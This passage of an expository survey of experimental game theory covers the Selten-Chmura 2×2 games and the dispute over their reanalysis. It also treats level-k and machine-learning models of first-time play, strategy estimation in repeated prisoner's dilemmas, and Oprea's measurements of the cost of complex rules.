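Rubinstein does not think that any of these approaches resolves the paradox. The models that limit or penalize states show only that it disappears when players cannot count to the end or when the penalty for doing so is too high. He finds the idea of keeping an opponent's memory busy intriguing, but doubts that people continue because they are occupied with something other than counting. He believes that players with all the time and talent they needed would still not stop at once, even in short games.

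The centipede experiments support him on this point. Few people stopped at the first move even in the four-move game, which was surely short enough for participants to keep track of. Limited memory may still matter in games of 50 or 100 rounds, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

Rubinstein's own explanation is that induction, although a standard tool in mathematics, is not part of ordinary human reasoning, so people must use other procedures in games with a known end. He did not know what these procedures were and thought finding out was one of the more exciting research tasks.

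## Which model best predicts how people play against changing opponents?

Experimenters can test many of these models by having participants play a different, anonymous opponent in every round. Participants then cannot reward or punish a particular person, so they can respond only to the behaviour of the whole population. The sampling models and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) describe this situation.

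### Twelve games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura (2008) compared five such theories on the same data in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. They ran 54 sessions with 16 participants each, 864 in total, mostly economics and law students. Each session was split into two groups of eight, in which four participants always chose the row and four the column. In each of 200 rounds, a computer randomly paired players within their group. Participants did not know about the two groups and thought they might play anyone in the room.

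This design produced 108 groups that could not influence one another, and each group played only one game. The students saw the payoff table and learned their opponent's choice after every round. They earned about €24 on average for up to two hours.

Each of the twelve games has two actions per player and only a mixed Nash equilibrium. This is game 1, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player plays left | Column player plays right |
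|---|---|---|
| **Row player plays up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Row player plays down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Up is better for the row player only if more than 10/11 of column players choose left. Left is better for the column player only if fewer than 1/11 of row players choose up. In the Nash equilibrium, therefore, about 9 per cent of row players choose up and about 91 per cent of column players choose left.

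The payoffs in game 1 always add up to 18, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Selten and Chmura used six such constant-sum games because students in a pilot of another kind of game had reported trying to cooperate. They paired each one with a game in which some payoffs include a bonus that the player's own action cannot affect. Game 7, for instance, is game 1 with 4 added to the row player's payoffs when the column player chooses right, and 4 added to the column player's payoffs when the row player chooses up. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game, and six played each game with bonuses. Nash equilibrium, QRE and action sampling predict the same behaviour in both games of a pair.

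### Learning from near misses

The fifth theory, impulse balance equilibrium, is Selten's own. It assumes that people adjust after a mistake, as a marksman who misses a tree to the right aims further left next time without calculating the best angle. A player who would have earned more from her other action feels an impulse towards it, and the more she would have gained, the stronger the impulse. In equilibrium, the impulses in the two directions balance on average.

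The theory also counts losses double. For the row player in game 1, it works as follows:

1. She can guarantee herself 9 by playing down, while up guarantees her nothing. Anything below 9 therefore feels like a loss.
2. The theory halves every gain above 9, so a payoff of 10 becomes 9.5. The payoffs of 9 and 0 stay the same.
3. If she plays up and meets right, she gets 0 instead of 9.5, an impulse of 9.5 towards down. If she plays down and meets left, she gets 9 instead of 9.5, an impulse of 0.5 towards up.
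4. Let p be the share of row players who choose up and q the share of column players who choose left. Her impulses balance when 9.5p(1 − q) = 0.5(1 − p)q.

The column player can guarantee herself 8. Halving her gains above that level turns her payoffs of 18 and 9 into 13 and 8.5, so her impulses balance when 5pq = 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q). Together with the row player's equation, this gives p of about 0.07 and q of about 0.58. Neither player has to know what the population does or work out a best reply.

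### What the students did

For action sampling, Selten and Chmura assumed that each player observes seven of her opponents' choices, following George Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can hold in short-term memory. In game 1, a row player then plays up only if all seven sampled choices were left, and a column player plays left only if all seven were down. The probabilities of up and left are therefore p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷, so the predicted frequencies are 6 per cent up and 66 per cent left. Selten and Chmura found that seven fitted the data better than any other sample size from two to ten. For payoff sampling, six trials of each action fitted best. For QRE, they looked for the single precision λ that best fitted all twelve games.

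| | Game 1: up (%) | Game 1: left (%) | Game 7: up (%) | Game 7: left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 69 | 14 | 56 |
| Nash equilibrium | 9 | 91 | 9 | 91 |
| QRE, λ = 8.84 (2008 estimate) | 7 | 88 | 7 | 88 |
| QRE, λ = 1.05 (corrected) | 4 | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Action sampling, 7 observations | 6 | 66 | 6 | 66 |
| Payoff sampling, 6 trials | 7 | 64 | 6 | 69 |
| Impulse balance | 7 | 58 | 10 | 63 |

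Selten and Chmura measured each theory's error for a group by adding the squared gaps between the predicted and observed frequencies of up and left. They averaged these errors over the groups in each game, then over the games. In game 1, the average error is 0.057 for Nash equilibrium, 0.021 for impulse balance, 0.011 for payoff sampling and 0.010 for action sampling. About 0.009 of each figure comes from differences between groups, which no theory that makes one prediction per game can explain.

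Across all twelve games, the paper ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. The differences between first and second place, and between second and third, were not statistically significant. Payoff sampling did better than impulse balance in the constant-sum games but worse in the others.

In five of the six pairs of games, row players chose up more often in the game with the bonus, and in the sixth the share choosing up fell by less than one percentage point. Impulse balance predicts an increase in all six pairs, whereas Nash equilibrium, QRE and action sampling predict no change. But impulse balance also predicts that more column players will choose left in game 7 than in game 1, and far fewer did.

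### The errors and the reply

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'*, reanalysed the data and found mistakes in the calculations. After they corrected these, Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four theories did about equally well. The estimate of λ in QRE fell from 8.84 to 1.05. At 8.84, players make so few errors that QRE is almost the same as Nash equilibrium, which is why it had seemed to do so badly. In game 1, the correction reduces QRE's error from 0.046 to about 0.013, close to the sampling models' errors.

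The published version, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment* (2011), also argues that impulse balance does well because it counts losses double. In data from earlier experiments, QRE and the sampling models beat impulse balance once they counted losses double too.

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, Selten, Chmura and Sebastian Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four theories were equally good. They used a permutation test, which takes the difference between two theories' errors in each group. If the theories were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the test flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed total.

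On this test, both sampling models beat QRE over all the games, though the advantage of action sampling was significant only at the 10 per cent level and that of payoff sampling at the 5 per cent level. Impulse balance beat QRE in the games that are not constant-sum. QRE did not beat any of the three in any comparison. The evidence against Nash equilibrium is much stronger, since all four alternatives beat it in both kinds of game.

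Selten and colleagues also replied that only one game provided the evidence that double-counting losses helps the other theories most. In their own twelve games, double-counting worsened the predictions of Nash equilibrium and both sampling models and made no significant difference to QRE overall.

### Do the fitted numbers carry over?

When Brunner and colleagues fitted the theories to several data sets, the best-fitting parameters varied widely. The best λ ranged from 0, which means choosing at random, to 3.62. Sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling.

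Some of the variation in λ may reflect the scale of the payoffs, but payoff scale can't explain variation in sample size. In game 1, action sampling predicts that 50 per cent of column players choose left if everyone observes one opponent, 66 per cent if everyone observes seven and 70 per cent if everyone observes twelve. Anyone predicting play in a new game has to choose a sample size before seeing any data.

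Selten and colleagues therefore prefer theories without adjustable parameters, such as impulse balance. Brunner and colleagues had argued that impulse balance is less suitable for empirical work because its weight on losses is fixed. An adjustable parameter helps describe how people differ between settings, but if researchers choose its value after seeing the data, the theory describes behavior rather than predicting it. Selten and Chmura had made a related complaint about studies that fit a separate λ to each game. With two actions per player, such a study has to explain only two numbers per game, and fitting λ accounts for about half of that.

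### Populations and individual players

A theory can predict how often a population takes each action without describing how anyone decides. In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) turned several of the theories into learning rules and tested them on the same 864 students. They simulated groups that followed each rule for 200 rounds and also tried to predict each student's next choice from that student's experience so far.

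Simulated groups behaved most like the real groups when they followed one of two rules. In impulse matching, a player adds up her past impulses towards each action and chooses each action in proportion to its total. In the other, she draws a few of her opponents' past choices at random and plays a best reply to them.

A more complicated existing rule, self-tuning experience-weighted attraction, best predicted what each student did next. It keeps a score for each action and adds the payoff whenever the player chooses that action. If the other action would have paid at least as much, that action's score rises by half of what it would have paid. Older rounds count for less when opponents are changing their behaviour. The player chooses the higher-scoring action more often, according to the logit formula.

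Only this rule and impulse matching predicted individual choices better than using each action's overall frequency as the forecast in every round. A learning rule based on payoff sampling did worse than a coin toss. Payoff sampling may therefore get the population averages right without describing well how these students chose. Its poor performance is not surprising, because the students knew the payoff table and saw their opponents' choices, so they didn't need to try each action separately.

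### Taking too little from a common resource

The Bonn games have no dominated actions. In the shared-resource game that Cárdenas and colleagues analysed, taking the maximum of 8 units always pays the most, so every smaller amount is dominated. Students kept choosing smaller amounts even with practice, taking an average of 5.2 units in the first five rounds and 5.3 in the last five. Most students tried several amounts, and fewer than 1 per cent took 8 in every round. In the groups that played twenty rounds, choices remained about as spread out as before.

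Action sampling cannot explain this because it rules out strictly dominated actions. Impulse balance gives no prediction. A player who takes 8 never wishes she had taken less, so there is no impulse away from 8 to balance the impulses towards it.

Cárdenas and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, in which 56 students played in groups of eight. Each student divided ten tokens between a safe investment that paid 0.05 per token and a shared one that paid 0.23 − 0.0025X per token, where X was the group's total in the shared investment. In the Nash equilibrium each student puts 8 tokens in the shared investment, but the group earns the most when students put in 4.5 on average.

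| Tokens in the shared investment | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (%) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 20.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 |
| One trial of each action (%) | 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| QRE, λ = 18.2 (%) | 5.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 19.9 |

Payoff sampling, in which a player tries each action once, predicts these choices about as well as QRE does. QRE fits the first experiment much better, but with a λ of 0.09, and this measure of rationality differs two-hundredfold between the experiments. Cárdenas and colleagues argue that such similar students playing such similar games cannot differ that much in rationality. When they required one λ for both experiments, the total squared error was 0.078 for QRE and 0.022 for payoff sampling. A test comparing the two models group by group found no significant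 difference over both experiments, though QRE did better in the first and payoff sampling in the second.

The comparison is also unfair to QRE because the two experiments' payoffs are on different scales. A player earned 320 points if everyone took 8 units in the first experiment, but only 0.66 if everyone invested 8 tokens in the second. A λ that implies moderate errors in the first experiment therefore implies almost random choice in the second. Payoff sampling with one trial of each action avoids this problem because its predictions don't depend on the scale.

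Villagers who manage common resources in everyday life also played the first game, and neither model predicts their choices well. They took 8 units less often than the students did, and they took 1 unit, the best amount for the group, twice as often. The best-fitting λ for them is 0, which would mean they chose at random. Cárdenas and colleagues find it more plausible that the villagers followed norms of restraint.

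### Playing a game for the first time

All these equilibrium theories assume that players know how others behave or can sample a population whose behaviour has stabilised. Someone who plays an unfamiliar game once has no sample and no reason to expect others to be in equilibrium.

Level-k models describe this situation better. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard definition. A level-0 player does not think about others, and the modeller specifies her behaviour, such as choosing at random. Each higher-level player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does, so a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

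Ayala Arad and Rubinstein designed a game to reveal these steps. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. If level-0 players choose at random, level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player asks for 15 or 16 half the time.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004), each player instead thinks she faces a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level depends on a parameter τ, the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, a level-3 player thinks 28 per cent of others are at level 0, 41 per cent at level 1 and 31 per cent at level 2. She expects about 26.8 on average from asking for 18 and about 23.8 from asking for 17, so she asks for 18, as level 2 does. *General Social Agents* (2025)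 points out that the model cannot predict anything until the researcher chooses τ, the same difficulty that QRE has with λ.

Choices do not always reveal a player's level. In game 1 from Bonn, row players at levels 1 and 2 both play down if level 0 chooses at random, and those at levels 3 and 4 both play up. Level-k models also do badly in the commons game, where only level-0 players take fewer than 8 units. To explain the dominated choices, about 93 per cent of the students would have to be at level 0. Level-0 players would take 1 unit as often as 7, but the students took 7 units two and a half times as often as 1.

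### Thousands of games

Most comparisons of these models use a few games that researchers picked by hand. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,208 computer-generated games with two actions per player, or 2,416 when each game is counted once from each player's side. Online, 4,673 people made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end, so the data describe first-time play.

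They trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model, to predict from the payoffs alone how often people would choose each action. Its accuracy is an estimate of how well any model could predict these choices. A model's "completeness" is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. A model that scores 100 per cent predicts as well as the network, which could still miss some of what people do.

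Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. A model in which players think one step ahead, dislike risk and make logit errors of the same size in every game scored 82 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the depth of reasoning and the size of the errors separately for each game, the score rose to 97 per cent. When they kept everyone at level 2 and let only the errors vary, it was 96 per cent. Games therefore seem to differ mainly in how accurately people respond, and much less in how many steps they think ahead.

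The model has one precision for a player's own choices, which averaged 9.3, and another for the choices she expects from her opponent, which averaged 1.1. If these estimates are taken at face value, people act as though others respond to payoffs much less sharply than they themselves do. QRE rules this out by assuming that players correctly anticipate one another's errors.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for the features that make a game difficult, and combined them into an index that anyone can calculate from the payoffs. Among them are:

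- whether a Nash equilibrium is also the best outcome for the players
- how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach an equilibrium
- how far a player has to trade off one action's advantages against the other's
- how large, variable and unequal the payoffs are

Suppose one action pays 17 or 30, depending on the opponent's move. It is harder to compare with an action that pays 34 or 15 than with one that pays 20 or 33, which is always better. In games that the index rated as difficult, people's choices depended less on which action paid more. Zhu and colleagues tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer over the games rated as difficult and were less sure of their answers, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so most of the variation in time and confidence has other causes.

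These results do not settle the dispute over the Bonn experiment. Zhu and colleagues excluded games with only a mixed equilibrium, the only kind that Selten and Chmura used. They also did not test the sampling models, and their participants had no results to sample. There is good reason to predict first choices in unfamiliar games using a model with limited steps of reasoning and errors that grow with difficulty. For players with 200 rounds of experience, the evidence supports QRE, impulse balance or either sampling model over Nash equilibrium, and slightly favors the sampling models over QRE.

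Larger data sets are also becoming available for games with more than two actions. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses the choices of 78,657 people in eight games on a classroom platform, including public goods and bargaining games. Some people choose the Nash equilibrium and others choose the action with the highest total payoff for the group, but many choices are neither.

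In *Machine Learning as a Tool to Detect and Validate Anomalous 2x2 Games*, Baron and colleagues (2026) look for games in which the theories fail. They registered an experiment with 200 participants and 120 games. They chose 80 of the games with a machine-learning procedure that searches for games where the standard theories make large errors, and took another 20 from earlier data in which the theories had done badly. The remaining 20 are ordinary games for comparison. They plan to compare Nash equilibrium, QRE, level-k and machine learning by how often each correctly predicts a participant's choice. Testing the games on new people matters because some of the earlier failures may have been chance results in one sample. Because the researchers chose most of the games for being hard to predict, the experiment can show where the theories fail but not how often they fail in ordinary games.

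## What strategies do people use when they meet the same opponent again and again?

Finite-automaton models make definite predictions about the strategies people will use against an opponent they meet repeatedly. Testing these predictions requires knowing people's strategies, but experimenters can observe only their moves.

### Why moves don't reveal the strategy

If two people cooperate with each other for ten rounds, each may be following tit-for-tat, grim, or a strategy of always cooperating. These strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, so we can't tell from their play which one either person is using.

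Even a defection by the opponent may not be enough to reveal which strategy a player is using. The table shows what four strategies do when the opponent defects once, in round 3 (C is cooperate, D is defect). Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating because it defects only after two defections in a row.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | C | C | D | C | C |
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C | C | C |
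| **Tit-for-two-tats** | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | C | D | C |
| **Grim** | C | C | C | D | D |

Tit-for-tat and grim differ only in round 5. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a match of at least three rounds in which the opponent defects and then cooperates again. If a match has a 50% chance of ending after each round, only a quarter of matches last that long.

### Estimating shares from a list

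Economists therefore estimate how common each strategy is, using a method called strategy frequency estimation. They list candidate strategies and assume that each participant uses one of them throughout, but makes the wrong move with some fixed probability. They then find the error rate and the share of participants using each strategy that make the observed moves most likely.

Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent, and a participant facing the opponent in the table plays C, C, C, D, C. Tit-for-tat produces these moves with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Grim produces them only with an error in round 5, and always cooperating only with an error in round 4, so each has probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. Always defecting would require four errors. The overall probability of the participant's moves is the average of these figures, weighted by each strategy's share. The computer picks the shares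 that maximize the product of all participants' probabilities. A participant whose opponent always cooperated provides no evidence about how common tit-for-tat is compared with grim, since her moves are equally likely under both.

The result depends on which strategies are on the list. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew. It estimated each strategy's share well, although it could miss strategies that fewer than 5 per cent of players used. It classified a simulated player who forgave defections at random as one who waits for three defections in a row before defecting, because random forgiveness was not on the list.

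### Matches with no known end

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students at New York University play the prisoner's dilemma on computers. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator 12. If both defected, each got 25, and if both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. After every round the computer continued the match with probability 1/2 or 3/4, which serves as the discount factor, and when a match ended it drew new pairs. Each student played between 23 and 77 matches in about 50 minutes.

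Two grim players are in equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least (50 − R)/25, where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation. This threshold is 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for R = 32, 40 and 48, so cooperation is possible in equilibrium in five of the six versions of the game. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match, across all matches, and the estimated share of each strategy late in the session. The last column is the average number of states, using the smallest machine that can carry out each strategy.

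| Chance of another round | R | First-round cooperation (%) | Always defect (%) | Tit-for-tat (%) | Grim (%) | Always cooperate (%) | Others (%) | Average states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 10 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 19 | 78 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 39 | 53 | 38 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 26 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 61 | 11 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 0 | 1.6 |
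| 3/4 | 48 | 85 | 0 | 56 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 2.2 |

These strategies are machines with very few states. Always defect and tit-for-tat together account for 80 per cent of the late data, and the "others" are nearly all students who defect for two rounds after their opponent defects and then start again.

People did not reliably cooperate just because cooperation could be an equilibrium. With practice, first-round cooperation fell from 31 to 22 per cent in the two versions of the game where cooperation was an equilibrium but a risky one. It fell from 29 to about 6 per cent where cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

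When R is 40 and the chance of another round is 3/4, a match lasts four rounds on average. A grim player earns 160 points against another grim player and 87 against someone who always defects. A player who always defects earns 125 against a grim player and 100 against another defector. Grim is therefore the better choice if at least 27 per cent of opponents play it. When R is 32, this threshold is 81 per cent, so cooperating makes sense only if a student is very sure of her opponents. In the three versions where the threshold is below 50 per cent, cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent on average, though it fell in three of the nine sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pools many such experiments and also finds more cooperation when it can be an equilibrium.

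Students also learned about one another much as action samplers do. A student whose last opponent had opened by cooperating was between 7 and 34 percentage points more likely to open the next match by cooperating, depending on the version of the game.

### Asking people for their strategies

The other approach is to ask players for their plans. The simplest questionnaire has five questions: what to do in round 1, and what to do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This allows 32 plans, including always defect, tit-for-tat and grim (a grim player cooperates only after mutual cooperation). It excludes tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the previous two rounds.

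In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had participants specify their strategies, and most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim. They also estimated strategies statistically from the participants' round-by-round choices. This recovered the specified strategies fairly well, which is reassuring about the 2011 results. The evidence for grim is clearer here than in 2011, when its estimated share was never significantly different from zero. I'd expect this difference, since short matches seldom distinguish grim from tit-for-tat.

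Other experiments let participants write rules that depend on more of the past rounds. Some of these longer rules cause cooperation to decline within a match, and the usual short list of strategies can leave them out. When people can also set probabilities for their actions, most use some randomness at first, but with practice they move towards the same three simple strategies.

People's beliefs about an opponent's strategy also matter. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants saw records of play and built small automata to explain them. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes. So a person whose opponent has always cooperated may well assume that the opponent would punish defection.

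### When moves go wrong

In all these experiments, people's moves took effect exactly as chosen. In real relationships, a friend may be late because of a train, and the other person can't tell whether it was deliberate. Fudenberg and colleagues added this uncertainty to the game. Their 384 participants at Harvard played matches of about eight rounds. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their opponent's had.

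At that rate, only about 12 per cent of eight-round matches have no reversals. Two players using the grim strategy will soon be defecting for good. Two tit-for-tat players will take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another reversal breaks the pattern.

Participants adapted. The table covers the sessions where cooperating gave the other player 8 points.

| Chance that a move is reversed | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
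|---|---|---|---|
| Still cooperates after opponent's first defection (%) | 42 | 77 | 66 |
| Returns to cooperation after punishing (%) | 19 | 47 | 32 |
| **Estimated shares (%)** | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats or tit-for-three-tats | 0 | 66 | 29 |
| Grim | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Grim that waits for two or three bad rounds | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Always cooperate | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 | 23 |
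| Others | 24 | 13 | 15 |
| Average states | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Not retaliating after an opponent's first defection takes memory. Tit-for-two-tats needs three states and tit-for-three-tats four, so people used larger machines when accidents made them useful. Many told the experimenters that they had treated a first defection as an accident. Oddly, people were more lenient when there were few accidents than when there were many, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave the reason open.

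Lenient strategies can be exploited. For example, a tit-for-two-tats player never punishes someone who defects every other round. The version of grim that waits for two bad rounds is more robust. A player could defect against it once without consequence if there were no accidents, but when accidents happen, a single defection is dangerous because the next accident may end cooperation for good. Under these conditions, the strategy is an equilibrium against itself when cooperation is worth 8 points to the other player.

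In none of the estimates did anyone play win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. The strategy does well in evolutionary models and was an equilibrium in these sessions, but it requires cooperating right after mutual defection, which probably seems foolish to people.

In the sessions where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more, yet between 14 and 23 per cent of participants always defected when the chance of a reversal was 1/8. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to the page *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's atlas of replications.

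### What does a state cost?

People may use small machines because they do well, so their use does not prove that states are burdensome. *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea, 2020) measured this burden directly by paying 275 people to act as automata.

A rule might be "type x until you see b, then type y forever", which is grim with the labels changed. The computer showed 20 random letters one at a time, and the participant typed her reply to each. If she made a mistake, she earned nothing for that run. After trying 14 rules, she stated the least she would accept to follow each one instead of doing the simplest possible job, typing one letter over and over for $2. The computer then drew a payment between $2 and $6 and gave her the harder rule if the payment was at least her minimum. Her answer affected which job she got but not what it paid, so it was best to answer honestly. The cost of the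 rule is her minimum less $2.

| Rule | States | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | $0.69 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | $1.00 |
| Three states, never settles | 3 | $1.29 |
| Four states, same number of extra transitions | 4 | $1.47 |
| Four states, two more transitions | 4 | $1.73 |
| Switch after the third b, start over after an a | 4 | $1.23 |

On average, another state added $0.24 to a rule's cost and another transition added $0.12, so Rubinstein's measure of complexity and Banks and Sundaram's each capture part of what makes a rule costly. Neither measure explains why grim costs so much less than tit-for-tat. Once grim turns hostile, the player no longer has to watch what the opponent does, and rules that end in such a state cost about $0.20 less.

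The experiment gives less support to the theory's practice of measuring a strategy by the size of the smallest machine that can play it. Oprea included a four-state rule that gives exactly the same replies as a two-state one. People wanted $1.79 to carry out the long version and $1.00 for the short one, so they evidently did not notice that they could shorten it. But they found counting easy. The rule in the last row of the table needs four states as a finite automaton, but a person can just keep a tally, and people wanted about $0.49 less for it than for other rules of its size.

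Practice mattered as much as a rule's structure. After people had followed one of the hardest rules ten times, those who had made almost no mistakes at the start wanted $0.48 less to do it again, the same reduction as if the rule had two fewer states. Half of this reduction disappeared when Oprea changed only the letters. Costs also varied a lot between people, and a few reported none.

Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether the effort of following a complex procedure changes what people choose. Their participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and the best procedure required keeping track of several states. Most people used a simpler procedure, and often earned less as a result. When the computer kept track of the past for them, they switched to the best procedure.

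### Threats that nobody uses

In Rubinstein's model, players drop punishments they never use, so they can cooperate only after an opening defection. People did not play this way in the most cooperative version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, where 85 per cent of first moves were cooperative and strategies that punish defection had an estimated share of 92 per cent.

A rough estimate suggests that punishing defection was usually worth the effort. In Oprea's experiment people had to carry out their chosen rule ten times for a single payment, so a cost of $1.00 for tit-for-tat comes to half a cent per move, or 2 cents for a match of four rounds. Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 87 points in such a match and always cooperating earns 48, a difference worth 23 cents in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. Retaliation therefore pays for itself if more than about 9 per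 cent of opponents always defect. The share was higher than that in five of the six versions, and the lowest of those five was 11 per cent.

The ability to respond to defection was of almost no use in the most cooperative version, where the estimated share of defectors late in the session was zero. The model implies that players there should drop it, but only 8 per cent did. Keeping it hardly seems careless, since dropping it would have saved only 2 cents a match and these students had seen defections in about 15 per cent of first rounds over the session. The 2-cent estimate uses a price from a different task in a different laboratory, and could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

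Chen's lean equilibrium, where a player keeps a threat if her opponent's cooperation depends on it, describes these students' play better than Rubinstein's condition does. An ordinary equilibrium with small errors also describes it better, and we can't distinguish the two with these data.

### When everyone knows the last round

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared matches of random length with matches of a fixed, known length equal to the average of the random ones. People cooperated more when the length was random, as the theory predicts, but they also cooperated in the fixed-length matches, where it predicts no cooperation.

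Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) combined the earlier experiments on games of known length with a new one. With experience, people settle on threshold strategies, in which they cooperate as long as the other player does, up to some round, and defect from then on. With more experience, the threshold moves to earlier rounds, in line with backward induction, but so slowly that a good deal of cooperation can remain when the session ends. How much people cooperate at first depends on the same calculation of risk as in matches of random length.

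This cooperation differs from that in Neyman's theorem, where players have no states to spare for counting rounds. A threshold strategy consists mostly of counting, yet people learn it readily. Oprea's tally rule suggests why they find it easier than its number of states implies.

People's expectations of each other may instead be what holds back the unravelling. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants during play how likely the other person was to cooperate. The answers were generally accurate, but in games of known length people were a little too optimistic in the late rounds. A player who expects her opponent to cooperate for longer than he will has less reason to defect early, and opponents have to defect before she expected a few times before she starts defecting one round earlier herself.
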